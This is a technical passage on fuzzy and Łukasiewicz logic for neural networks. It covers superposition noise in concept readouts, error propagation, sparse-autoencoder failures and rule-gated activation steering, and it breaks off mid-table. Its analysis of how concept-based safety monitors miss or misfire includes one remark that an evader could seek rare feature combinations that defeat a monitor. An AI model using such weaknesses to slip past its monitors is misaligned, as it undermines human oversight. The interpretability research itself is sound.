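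The constants are necessary because the scaling maps 0 to the truth value 1/2, and plain Łukasiewicz logic then cannot even express x + y. Since ¬ reverses the sign of a scaled value, replacing y with ¬x in a formula for x + y would give a formula for x + (−x). That formula would always have the value 1/2, but by McNaughton's theorem no formula of the plain logic does.

Long formulas also make the correspondence hard to use. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) avoids them by giving each unit's output its own variable. Side formulas relate these variables, so the procedure never copies one unit's formula into another. Side formulas can also replace division. For example, requiring Z to equal ¬(Z ⊕ Z) forces Z = 1 − 2Z, so Z must be 1/3.

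For networks with inputs between 0 and 1, rational weights, ReLU hidden units and clipped outputs, the resulting description grows at most polynomially with the size of the network. The program took less than five seconds on average for random networks with 500 units. Preto and Finger mainly want to use such descriptions to verify properties of networks by computer, and they concede that people may not be able to interpret large formulas.

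### Networks trained to become formulas

Another approach is to train networks whose formulas are short enough to read. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026), training pushes every weight towards −1, 0 or 1 and every bias towards an integer. A clipped unit with p weights of 1, n weights of −1 and a bias of 1 − p computes the conjunction of p inputs and the negations of n others. With a bias of n, it computes their disjunction.

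For example, a unit with weights of 1 for "medicine" and "asks for a dose", a weight of −1 for "fiction", and a bias of −1 computes "medicine, and asks for a dose, and not fiction". If "fiction" is at 0.02, the unit's output for the running message is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.02 − 1 = 0.28. Units with other integer biases may not match a single connective, and one then has to search for the closest formula.

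Leandro tested three training methods on six small datasets, with ten runs for each combination. Mean accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%. Only one formula needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial robot-classification problem, and is ¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour), where each name stands for a particular shape or colour. This formula classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, but the same method averaged 71.4% over its ten runs on that dataset. Because all the inputs are 0 or 1, Boolean logic gives the same classifications, so the result does not favour Łukasiewicz logic over Boolean logic.

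A formula for heart disease makes more use of graded values. It combines five of 22 features, including blood pressure and the number of narrowed vessels, and Leandro reports an accuracy of 85.0% on held-out patients. However, the table of results lists an accuracy of 60.0% for all ten runs of that training method, about what a network would score if it classified every patient as healthy. Either the 85.0% comes from a different run or one of the figures is wrong.

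### From representation to meaning

Zhang and Bölcskei's idea in 2024 was that extracted formulas describe, in logical terms, the data a network has learned from. It is tempting to go further and conclude that Łukasiewicz logic is the right logic for the network's concepts. That argument needs four premises:

1. The network computes the truth function of a Łukasiewicz formula.
2. The concepts are variables in that formula, or parts of it.
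3. The formula's connectives show how the network combines the concepts.
4. The right logic for the concepts is the one in which the network combines them.

Language models do not meet the first condition. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention layers. An attention layer multiplies weights by values, and because both depend on the text, their product is curved. The layer computes the weights with exponentials and a division, and normalisation layers divide the internal state by a measure of its size. Many models also replace ReLU with smooth functions.

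Heiman and colleagues can represent products of variables by adding the product conjunction to the logic. But the logic then contains both conjunctions, so the argument would no longer favor either one. Preto and Finger suggest approximate descriptions for networks that are not piecewise linear, but the existence of a close approximation is no evidence that "and" means max(0, x + y − 1). Piecewise linear functions can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded range, including xy, so the extended Łukasiewicz logics can approximate the product conjunction too.

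Even in a pure ReLU network, the variables in the theorem are the network's inputs, such as a patient's blood pressure, whereas the concept "medicine" is read out from a hidden state. A linear probe for it is not part of the network, so the network's formula need not contain anything that corresponds to the concept.

One could cut the network at the layer where the readout applies and look for a formula for the later layers. Its variables would be the thousands of entries of the hidden state, but a concept is usually a direction across many of them. SAE units work better as variables because the hidden state is roughly a sum of their directions, so the later layers roughly compute a function of the units' values. The formula would then have a variable for every unit in the dictionary and would leave out whatever the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

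The connectives in such a formula also depend on the scale of the concepts. Suppose a later unit computes clip(u + v − 1) from two SAE units with values u and v. If both values stay between 0 and 1, this is a conjunction. But if they can reach 2, they have to be halved to give truth values x and y, and the unit then computes clip(2x + 2y − 1). This is 1 whenever either concept is completely true, so the same unit now behaves more like "or". Nothing in the network determines which scale is right, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles the unit's values without affecting the network's output.

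Preto and Finger set the scale by dividing each hidden unit by its maximum, which they calculate by adding its positive weights to its bias. This is enough to describe the network exactly. But a truth value of 1 then means only that the unit has reached the highest value its weights allow, which actual messages might never produce.

Even with a fixed scale, Łukasiewicz formulas can combine two concepts in different ways. The strong conjunction gives the running message 0.3, and the minimum, which the logic can also define, gives 0.6. Another formula first applies clip(10x − 5) to each activation. This function is 0 up to 0.5 and 1 from 0.6 upwards, so both concepts and their conjunction become completely true. Except when an activation is between 0.5 and 0.6, this formula gives the same result as thresholding followed by Boolean logic. An operator who knows only that a network has a Łukasiewicz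 formula therefore can't tell whether "both" means 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The operator would have to read the formula, which may be too long to read, and an equivalent formula may use different connectives.

The fourth premise, which takes the meaning of concepts from the way a network combines them, faces a more general objection: a language can express a computation without giving the meaning of the quantities in it. Heiman and Kuusisto, with Veeti Ahvonen, have also used a Boolean logic to characterise networks that use floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store them. If expressing the computation were enough, Boolean logic would be the right logic for the same concepts. Similarly, probability is not truth-functional, even though computers calculate it with Boolean circuits.

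The unit that outputs ReLU(x + y − 1) can be interpreted in two ways without changing its weights. If the inputs 0.7 and 0.6 are the degrees of truth of two propositions, the output of 0.3 can be the degree of truth of their conjunction. If the inputs are probabilities, 0.3 is the lower Fréchet bound on the probability that both propositions are true.

The best defence of Łukasiewicz logic appeals to individual units rather than the general theorem. Some philosophers hold that a concept's meaning lies at least partly in its role within the system that uses it. On that view, a network combines two concepts by Łukasiewicz conjunction if one of its units computes ReLU(x + y − 1) from their activations x and y, and the network's behaviour depends on that unit. This is possible in practice, since researchers have built networks that compute many conjunctions at once with similar units.

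An experimenter can also test the claim by changing one concept's activation and measuring the unit's output, because the Łukasiewicz conjunction, the product and the minimum respond by different amounts. If the output matches the Łukasiewicz prediction across the range of activations, that logic is the right one for predicting how this part of the network responds to the two concepts.

The reply is convincing for predictions about the network, but the steering rule is about the message. To estimate how likely the running message is to contain both concepts, an operator should use the measured joint probability of 0.52, even if a unit inside the network outputs 0.3.

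## Interference from superposition and errors in composed formulas

Superposition makes readouts of concept activations inexact. This affects an operator whether it multiplies two activations, takes the smaller one or looks up a measured joint probability, because each calculation starts from readouts. The error in a rule's result depends on the size of the readout errors, the rule's connectives, and whether the readout errors tend to occur together.

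### The error in one readout

Suppose the internal state is a sum of feature directions, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength of its feature. The simplest readout for a concept multiplies the state, entry by entry, with the concept's own direction and adds up the products. Doing the same with two directions gives their overlap, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and negative for directions that point in roughly opposite ways. The readout of concept A is then

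readout of A = f_A + f₁ × overlap(A, 1) + f₂ × overlap(A, 2) + …

Here f_A is the true strength of A, and the terms for all the other active features together make up the interference. Shi and colleagues add a term for anything in the internal state that is not a feature.

Suppose the direction for "medicine" has an overlap of 0.3 with "hospital" and −0.1 with "sport". If a message about a hospital's football team activates "hospital" and "sport" at strength 1 each, the readout for "medicine" is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, even though the message doesn't mention medicine.

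Nobody knows all the overlaps in a real model, but random directions give a first estimate. The squared entries of a unit vector in 4,096 dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096. The overlap of a random direction with a fixed one behaves like a single entry, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, the variances of their overlaps add up to 50/4,096, so the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.11.

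An absent concept has a true strength of 0, so its readout consists of interference alone. To pass a threshold of 0.5, the interference has to be about 4.5 standard deviations above its average. If it follows a bell curve, this happens about 3 times in a million. A dictionary of 100,000 concepts would then produce about 0.3 false activations per token, or one every three or four tokens. The rate depends heavily on how many features are active:

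| Active features | Standard deviation of the interference | Chance that an absent concept passes 0.5 | False activations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 8 in 100 billion | 0.000008 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 in a million | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 7 in 10,000 | 69 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2 in 100 | 1,180 |

With 50 active features, nearly every concept above the threshold is really present. With 100, about 40% of the concepts above it are false.

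The opposite error, where a concept at strength 1 falls below 0.5, is much rarer because far fewer concepts are present than absent. With 50 active features, it happens about once in 8,000 tokens. It is more common for concepts of intermediate strength. If the true strengths in the example message are 0.7 for "medicine" and 0.6 for "asks for a dose", interference with a standard deviation of 0.11 pushes the first below 0.5 in about 4% of cases and the second in about 18%. The Boolean rule would therefore miss about a fifth of such messages.

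*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same variance and tests the bell-curve estimate in simulations with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions. The estimate was close to the observed failure rates when failures were rare, which is the case that matters here.

### Directions in trained networks

Training cannot reduce the average overlap much below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total squared overlap of any set of directions. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is only 4% below the random value. Training can still influence which pairs overlap.

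Features that rarely occur together can have strongly overlapping directions with little harm to the network's performance. Features that often occur together may also have similar directions, because each is evidence for the other. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December". Their overlap usually helps a readout, but it misleads for a text about Christmas in July. "Medicine" and "asks for a dose" probably overlap for the same reason. If their overlap is 0.2, a message that is fully about medicine and asks for nothing gives "asks for a dose" a readout of 0.2, even without interference from other features.

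Features also differ in strength. One feature at strength 10 adds as much variance as a hundred features at strength 1, and Vompa reports that a few coefficients in a language model have extreme values. The random estimate is therefore probably too low for concepts related to a strongly active feature and could be too high for others.

### How errors pass through a connective

If each readout is within e of its true value, and all values are between 0 and 1, then the minimum of several readouts is within e of the true minimum. No readout is more than e below its true value, so the smallest readout can't be more than e below the smallest true value. By the same reasoning, it can't be more than e above it. The same bound holds for the maximum.

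The Łukasiewicz conjunction adds up its parts' shortfalls from 1, so if each of n parts can be off by e, the result can be off by n times e. The product has the same limit, because changing one factor by e changes the product by at most e when the other factors are at most 1. The product comes close to this limit only when all the factors are close to 1.

Under Boolean logic, errors don't change a formula's value if every margin is larger than e. Otherwise they can flip it from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. A false conjunction is less sensitive to errors than a true one, because it stays false as long as one absent concept's activation is more than e below its threshold.

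The table shows the range of values that errors can produce for the running message and for a rule with ten concepts at 0.9.

| | 0.7 and 0.6, no error | Errors up to 0.1 | Ten at 0.9, no error | Errors up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |
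| Boolean, thresholds at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If errors in the running message could reach 0.11 instead of 0.1, its Boolean value could be 0 or 1.

Negation defined as 1 − a leaves the size of an error in a unchanged. The Łukasiewicz implication can at most double an error, and the Gödel and product residua can amplify it without limit because of how they behave near zero.

A gate turns each value into a decision, so an error matters only if it moves the value across the gate. With a gate at 0.5, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz verdicts on the running message do not change as long as each readout is within about 0.1 of its true value. The product's verdict can change when both readouts are only 0.06 too high, since 0.76 × 0.66 ≈ 0.50. These errors shift the product less than the Łukasiewicz conjunction, but the product starts closer to the gate.

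The limits of n times e describe the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum. With ten readouts, each with a standard deviation of 0.11, the sum in the Łukasiewicz conjunction has a standard deviation of 0.35, about a third of the value for identical errors. Errors don't cancel in a minimum, which selects the readout with the largest downward error. If ten concepts all have a true strength of 0.7, their smallest readout averages only 0.53, and it is below 0.5 in about 30% of cases. A long rule under Gödel or Boolean logic therefore misses more often than one would expect from the accuracy of any single readout.

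### Detection and false alarms in compound rules

Suppose each thresholded readout detects its concept in 95% of the messages that contain it and falsely detects it in 2% of the others. The table shows the resulting rates for conjunctions. The ranges come from the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any dependence between the errors.

| Concepts in the rule | Detection, independent errors | Detection, any dependence | False alarms with no concept present, independent errors | The same, any dependence | False alarms with all but one present, independent errors |
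|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90–95% | 0.04% | 0–2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 86% | 85–95% | 0.0008% | 0–2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 77% | 75–95% | below 0.000001% | 0–2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 50–95% | practically 0 | 0–2% | 1.3% |

Adding concepts to a rule eliminates false alarms only for messages that contain none of the concepts. When a message contains all but one, mistakenly detecting the missing concept is enough to cause a false alarm, so the rate hardly falls as the rule grows.

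Near misses, messages that contain only one of the steering rule's two concepts, can cause most of its false alarms. Suppose that in every 1,000 messages, 1 contains both concepts, 100 contain exactly one, and the rest contain neither. Among 100,000 messages, the rule then fires correctly on about 90 and wrongly on about 226, of which about 190 contain one concept and 36 contain neither. About 70% of its alarms are false, although each readout is right at least 95% of the time.

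Joining concepts with "or" increases false alarms instead. If errors are independent, a rule that fires on any of ten concepts raises a false alarm on 18% of the messages that contain none of them. "Not" turns misses into false alarms and false alarms into misses, so if a readout misses 5% of fiction, the condition "and not fiction" wrongly accepts that 5%.

Assuming independent errors is reasonable when the directions are random, because the correlation between the interference in two readouts then equals the overlap of their directions, which is usually close to 0. The assumption fails if another feature overlaps with both directions.

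### A third feature that overlaps with both concepts

Suppose the network also has a feature for nutrition labels, which list substances, like texts about medicine, and amounts, like texts about doses. Suppose its direction overlaps by 0.4 with both "medicine" and "asks for a dose". If this feature has a strength of 1.5 in a message where neither concept is present, both readouts are 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never overlap this much, since 0.4 is more than 25 standard deviations from the average, but training on related concepts might produce such overlaps.

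All the logics start from the same wrong values, 0.6 for each readout. Boolean logic with thresholds at 0.5 makes the conjunction true, while the minimum gives 0.6, the product 0.36 and the Łukasiewicz conjunction 0.2. Treating the readouts as probabilities gives Fréchet bounds of 0.2 and 0.6 on the joint probability, which exclude the correct value of 0. A gate that opens at 0.5 happens to stay shut under the product and the Łukasiewicz conjunction. But at a strength of 2, both readouts are 0.8, and all four conjunctions open the gate.

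Choosing a different connective does not help. A second message, without a nutrition label, could contain both concepts at a true strength of 0.6. Its readouts would also be 0.6 and 0.6, so any connective applied to them would either open the gate for both messages or keep it shut for both.

The shared feature also makes the two errors dependent. Suppose that among messages containing neither concept, 1% have a strong nutrition-label feature that sets off both readouts. In the other 99%, each readout raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the other. Each readout then has a false-alarm rate of about 2%, as in the table. If the errors were independent across all these messages, both readouts would go wrong in 0.04% of them. The actual rate is 1.01%, about 25 times higher, which testing each readout separately would not reveal.

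An operator could measure the joint frequency for the running message, which would give the right average for the messages in the sample. If 200 messages have both readouts near 0.6, and 80 of them contain both concepts while the other 120 are nutrition labels, the joint probability is 0.4. But if the system later serves a supermarket, where such labels are ten times as common, the probability falls to 80/1,280, or about 0.06, even though the readouts are the same.

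The internal state contains the information needed to separate the two messages. The readout for nutrition labels is 1.5 in the first message, but only 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 in the second. An operator who knows about this feature can subtract its contribution, or choose readout directions at right angles to the feature's direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) stress in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a concept's readout direction can differ from the direction in which the network stores it, as long as the readout direction is nearly at right angles to the directions that store the other features.

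If the two concepts' own directions are at right angles, the corrected readouts increase the noise from other, random features by only 11%, from 0.11 to about 0.12. A linear probe can learn this correction if its training data include nutrition labels marked as non-medical. A third probe, trained on the conjunction, can also learn it because its input is the whole internal state.

Decoders that estimate many features together can also separate the two messages. One such decoder, matching pursuit, finds the feature with the largest readout, subtracts its contribution from the internal state and repeats the search on what remains. For the first message, it finds the nutrition label at 1.5, and subtracting it leaves both other readouts at 0. Vompa compared an SAE that uses matching pursuit with a standard one by replacing internal states in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with each SAE's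 reconstructions. Prediction loss rose by 0.04 with matching pursuit and by 0.10 with the standard SAE. The test didn't check whether individual concepts were read correctly.

No decoder can recover some combinations of active features from the internal state. Shi and colleagues describe three features whose directions lie in a plane at angles of 120°. When only one is active, a readout that sets negative values to 0 recovers its strength exactly. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the internal state is 0, the same as when none is active. A rule that requires all three concepts could never fire in that case.

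### The width needed for linear readouts

Garg and colleagues prove that a layer width of order k² log m is enough for linear readouts to be accurate for every combination of at most k active features out of m, and that nearly as much is necessary. The k² factor comes from requiring accuracy in the worst case. Keeping every overlap between feature directions below e/k keeps the total interference from k features below e, and random directions have overlaps that small only if the width grows with (k/e)².

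Their construction needs a width of about 460,000 to keep errors below 0.5 when 50 of 100,000 features are active. Vompa's weaker requirement is that the readouts are accurate with high probability for one combination of features fixed in advance. The necessary width then grows with k instead of k². By Vompa's formula, a width of about 6,700 gives a 99% chance that all 100,000 readouts have errors below 0.5.

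The two results are compatible because the interference partly cancels in most combinations, but in a few nearly all of it adds up in the same direction. Ordinary messages may seldom contain those few combinations, but someone trying to evade a monitor could look for them.

Garg and colleagues prove their bounds for graded strengths between −1 and 1. They also prove that Boolean features need nearly the same width if a linear readout and a threshold must classify every combination correctly. Reading features as present or absent therefore saves little width in the worst case. Adding a bias and an increasing function such as a sigmoid does not help either, because if the function's output separates present from absent, the sum inside it does too.

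Nonlinear decoders can recover the features when the width is of order k log(m/k). *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that a linear decoder can recover from those that require a nonlinear one. A linear probe may therefore fail to recover a concept that the network stores.

### Computing "and" with overlapping features

Reading a feature is easier than computing a new one from it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes "and" for every pair of m features with far fewer than one unit per pair.

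A single unit can compute one conjunction as ReLU(x + y − 1). In the construction, each unit adds up a random selection of features and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two of them are present. A unit that includes "medicine", "asks for a dose" and "French" would therefore also respond to a French message about medicine. The value of "medicine and asks for a dose" is the average of all the units that include both concepts. If 1 in 100 of these units also includes "French", a French message about medicine that does not ask for a dose produces an average of 0.01, while an English one that does ask for a dose produces 1. The errors stay small because few features are active at once.

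If the m features already overlap in the layer's input, the width must grow roughly with the square root of m. The construction shows what is possible in principle, but its published bounds contain large logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues calculate that one of these factors is about 25 billion for a million features.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that wide layers with random weights already make all these conjunctions readable. So if a third probe reads "medicine and asks for a dose" perfectly, that is no evidence that the network uses the conjunction.

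*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that neural networks can store far more features than they can compute. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but a network of width n that can be set to compute any chosen list of conjunctions can compute at most about n²/log n of them.

This limit exists because the weights have to record which conjunctions are on the list. There are about 5 billion pairs of 100,000 features, so specifying one pair takes about 32 bits. A layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights of 8 bits each holds about 134 million bits, enough to specify about 4 million pairs. The limit does not apply to a fixed task, such as computing all pairs, because the weights then don't have to record a choice of pairs.

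### Thresholding as error correction

When a formula contains other formulas, errors can grow at each level. Joining two parts by the product or the Łukasiewicz conjunction can double an error, so a readout error of 0.05 can become 0.1 after one level, 0.2 after two and 0.8 after four, where the formula contains 16 concepts. Hänni and colleagues face the same problem in deep networks and insert a correction layer after each layer of conjunctions. If the interference is small enough, this layer moves values near 0 closer to 0 and values near 1 closer to 1.

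Adler and Shavit remove all the errors before the next layer. Their network represents each feature by a random set of units and reads it by averaging over that set. The average is small for absent features, so a threshold at 1/2 recovers the exact values. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a network of width n can simulate circuits of width about n^1.5 with the approximate approach and nearly n² with thresholding after each stage.

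There is some evidence that trained networks correct errors too. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, a finding that small changes to GPT-2's internal states hardly affect its output. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their routing methods in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

These constructions for computing conjunctions all assume Boolean features. If every feature is exactly 0 or 1, all t-norms give the same conjunction, so we can't use the theory to tell which one suits graded activations. Correcting errors by rounding also depends on this assumption, because rounding 0.6 up to 1 removes an error if the true value is 1 but introduces one if the true value is 0.6.

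An operator could round to more levels, but it would then correct only smaller errors. With levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, rounding would correct only errors below 0.125. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.11, about a quarter of the readouts for concepts at the three middle levels would round to the wrong level.

The results also assume that few features are active at once. For a general number k of active features, the width that Adler and Shavit need contains a factor of k × 2ᵏ, which exceeds 10¹⁶ for k = 50.

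When each concept is either present or absent, the theory supports thresholding each readout before applying "and". Suppose ten concepts are all present at strength 1 and interference lowers each readout to 0.9. Thresholding restores them to 1, while without it the product is 0.35 and the Łukasiewicz conjunction is 0. For the nutrition label, however, thresholding raises the readouts of two absent concepts to 1, and no later step can detect the error.

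The network itself may also be unable to combine concepts that thresholds separate perfectly. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable by a threshold, with very small margins, while no single additional layer makes their conjunction separable. A rule applied outside the network is unaffected because the operator's program combines the exact yes-or-no values.

### SAE units that miss their own concept

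SAE units can also fail for a reason unrelated to random interference. In feature absorption, a unit for a general concept does not activate when a unit for a more specific concept does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a unit for words that start with S, which may fail to activate on "short" because a unit for that word activates instead.

Shi and colleagues explain why training encourages this. Suppose "ibuprofen" occurs only with "medicine", and each has its own direction. An SAE with one unit for each concept activates both units on a message about ibuprofen. In another SAE, the "ibuprofen" unit contributes both directions, and the "medicine" unit stays off whenever "ibuprofen" is present. Both SAEs reconstruct every internal state perfectly, but training favours the second because it activates only one unit on that message instead of two.

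In the steering rule, "medicine" may therefore have an activation of exactly 0 on the message "How much ibuprofen can I take?" Every t-norm then gives the conjunction the value 0, and the Boolean rule does not fire either. The rule would miss a clear request because the request is specific. Lowering the threshold doesn't help unless it reaches 0, and then every message counts as medicine.

Absorption also causes errors in implications from specific to general concepts. In "If the message is about ibuprofen, it is about medicine", the first part has the value 1 and the second has the value 0, so all the implications considered earlier give the rule the value 0. A monitor that treats the rule as a constraint would raise an alarm, and an operator who estimates the conditional probability from these units would find it close to 0. A condition such as "and not about medicine" would wrongly hold.

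Absorption is usually measured on the first letters of words. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), researchers find the direction that represents a letter, select the SAE units that best detect it, and count the cases where those units fail. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates for larger dictionaries and stronger penalties on active units. If two units in a rule each missed 35% of their cases independently, the rule would detect only 42% of the messages it should. Rates for concepts such as "medicine" could be quite different, and the published rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

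In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad unit with several narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary that has units for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. An operator who picks only one of the narrow units will miss most of the concept. Joining them with "or" restores it if the operator finds them all. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting so that the narrow units together cover about the same cases as the broad one and hardly overlap. It then matters little which definition of "or" the logic uses, because the units are rarely active together.

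Splitting sometimes produces more useful units, as when a unit for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But units can also split where there is no real distinction. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data made from only two features, on which a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 units got a better training score than the best dictionary with two.

An SAE can also learn a single unit for two concepts that often occur together, because its training favors fewer active units. If it learns a unit for "asks for a dose of medicine", the separate units for "medicine" and "asks for a dose" may be inactive on messages that contain both. Any conjunction of the separate units then fails on those messages, and the combined unit is the better readout.

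Good reconstruction does not rule out these problems. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with known features, some of which occurred only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered all the features. None showed the complete merging that theory predicts for such data, so failures may often be less clear-cut than in the ibuprofen example.

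Larger dictionaries do not reliably solve this problem. Shi and colleagues review a comparison of more than 200 SAEs in which increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 units improved reconstruction for every design but increased absorption for all except Matryoshka. Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested within larger ones, which helps it keep general units alongside specific ones.

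An operator can look for absorption by training a linear probe for the same concept as the SAE unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking inputs where the probe responds strongly and the SAE unit is inactive. If another active unit's direction is similar to the probe's, that unit has probably absorbed part of the concept. The operator can then use "or" to add that unit to the rule, or use the probe instead.

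## Interventions specified by logical rules

The steering rule has two parts that can fail separately: the gate and the edit, which is the change that the rule makes to the network's internal state. If v is a direction for caution, α the full strength of the push and g the gate's output, the internal state h becomes

h′ = h + g × α × v

A logic that suits the gate may not suit the edit, because the gate estimates a property of the message and the edit changes what the network does.

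### Gates that switch and gates that scale

Under Boolean logic, g is 0 or 1. With thresholds at 0.5, the running message gets the full push. If its value for "asks for a dose" were 0.501 instead of 0.6, it would still get the full push, but at 0.499 it would get none, so two nearly identical messages can receive quite different answers.

A fuzzy gate avoids this jump by using the value of the condition as g. The running message then gets 60% of the full push under the Gödel t-norm, 42% under the product and 30% under the Łukasiewicz t-norm. This is sensible only if 60% of the push has roughly 60% of the effect. Helff and colleagues measured how the effect depends on strength when they tested ActivationReasoning with the language model Gemma 2 9B on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions:

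| Strength of the push | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33% | 75% | 94% | 77% | 34% |

If the full steering strength is 0.4, a gate value of 0.5 halves it to 0.2, and only 33% of the answers are correct. Guessing would get 50%, and the same model without steering got about 48%, although it received the problems in a different form. Steering at half strength seems to have been worse than not steering, perhaps because the model often gave neither answer.

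A model's caution may vary more smoothly with intervention strength than its choice between two words does. An operator can check this by measuring the effect at several strengths, and then assign each gate value the strength that produces the intended effect.

Fuzzy gates also rarely close completely, because a probe never outputs exactly 0. If both readouts are 0.05 on messages that have nothing to do with medicine, the Gödel gate applies 5% of the push to every such message, and the product gate applies 0.25%. The Łukasiewicz gate stays shut until the two readouts sum to more than 1, a strictness that is awkward in long rules but useful here.

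For a probabilistic gate, let p be the probability that the message is a request for a dose of medicine, M the cost of missing such a request and U the cost of steering unnecessarily. Without steering, the expected cost is pM. With steering, it is (1 − p)U, if the edit always works and does no harm on real requests. Steering is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)U, which means when

p > U/(U + M)

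If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary push, the cut-off is 1/10, as in the earlier example. The joint probability for the running message is at least 0.3 however the concepts depend on each other, so the gate should open. The dependence affects the decision only when the cut-off is between 0.3 and 0.6, where a miss is about 0.7 to 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary push.

The edit's reliability also affects the cut-off. If steering prevents the harm in only a share s of real requests, the condition becomes p > U/(U + sM). When s is 0.5 and M is still nine times U, the cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.18, because the edit prevents less harm but has the same side effects.

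Minimising expected loss usually leads to an all-or-nothing edit. Suppose a push at a fraction g of full strength prevents a fraction g of the harm M and causes a fraction g of the loss U from an unnecessary edit. If p is the probability that the edit is needed, the expected loss is p(1 − g)M + (1 − p)gU. This is linear in g, so it is lowest at g = 0 or g = 1. A partial push is better only if it prevents most of the harm or causes little of the unnecessary loss. For example, if half strength prevents 80% of the harm and causes 20% of the unnecessary loss, then when p is 0.5 and M equals U, its expected loss is 0.2M, compared with 0.5M for no push or a full one.

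### Edits that make a compound true or false

A rule's goal can also be a compound. Suppose the operator wants the answer to be "cautious and friendly", and the readouts for a draft answer are 0.4 for "cautious" and 0.8 for "friendly". The table shows how much the compound's value increases when an edit raises one of these readouts by 0.1.

| Logic | Before the edit | "Cautious" raised to 0.5 | "Friendly" raised to 0.9 |
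|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Boolean, thresholds at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As in training, only raising the weaker concept increases the Gödel t-norm (the minimum), while raising either concept helps under the other two. A search for edits that raise the product could therefore make the answer friendlier without making it more cautious. The minimum is the better target for a safety goal because strengthening one concept can't compensate for weakness in the other.

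Making a conjunction false raises a different problem, because there are several ways to do it. If a rule forbids answers that both name a medicine and state a dose, three of the four combinations of truth values satisfy it. The answer can name the medicine without a dose, state a dose without naming the medicine, or do neither. With ten concepts, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations make the conjunction false.

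The smallest edit that makes a conjunction false lowers the concept closest to its threshold. If "names a medicine" reads 0.7 and "states a dose" reads 0.6, lowering the dose readout to just below 0.5 is enough, and the result is a reasonable answer without a dose. If the readouts were swapped, the smallest edit would remove the medicine's name and keep the dose, which could be worse than no edit. Both edits make the conjunction false, so the logic gives no reason to prefer one.

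The same happens with implications. An edit can satisfy "if the answer states a dose, it includes a warning" by adding the warning or by deleting the dose. An operator who cares which one happens has to specify a separate goal for each concept. Even then, editing one concept can change another. If their directions overlap by 0.2, lowering one readout by 0.15 along its own direction also lowers the other by 0.03.

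### ActivationReasoning

The most complete system that connects rules to steering is ActivationReasoning, which Helff and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It works in four steps.

1. It builds a readout for each concept from SAE units. Using labelled tokens, it finds the units whose average activation differs most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. A readout can be a single unit, a weighted average of several, or a small decision tree over many units.
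2. It compares each readout with the threshold that gives the best balanced accuracy on the labelled tokens. The system stores how far the readout exceeds the threshold, but passes only "true" to the rules.
3. It applies the rules by forward chaining. Whenever all the conditions of a rule are true, it adds the conclusion as a new truth, and it repeats this until no rule adds anything.
4. It steers the model towards the conclusion by adding the matching SAE directions to the internal state. The push is proportional to the length of the state, so with a single direction a strength of 0.4 adds a vector 40% as long as the state itself.

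The strength is the same however far the readouts exceed their thresholds, so both the gate and the edit are Boolean.

Helff and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of reasoning problem. PrOntoQA uses invented words, as in "each lempus is a vumpus", and the task is to decide whether a statement follows after one, three or five steps. Rail2Country describes a train whose three cars have the colours of a country's flag, and the task is to name the country. Its harder version replaces colour words with comparisons such as "like a tomato". ProverQA contains more natural language and also allows the answer "uncertain". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

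| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With ActivationReasoning | Gemma 2 9B | With ActivationReasoning | GPT-4o |
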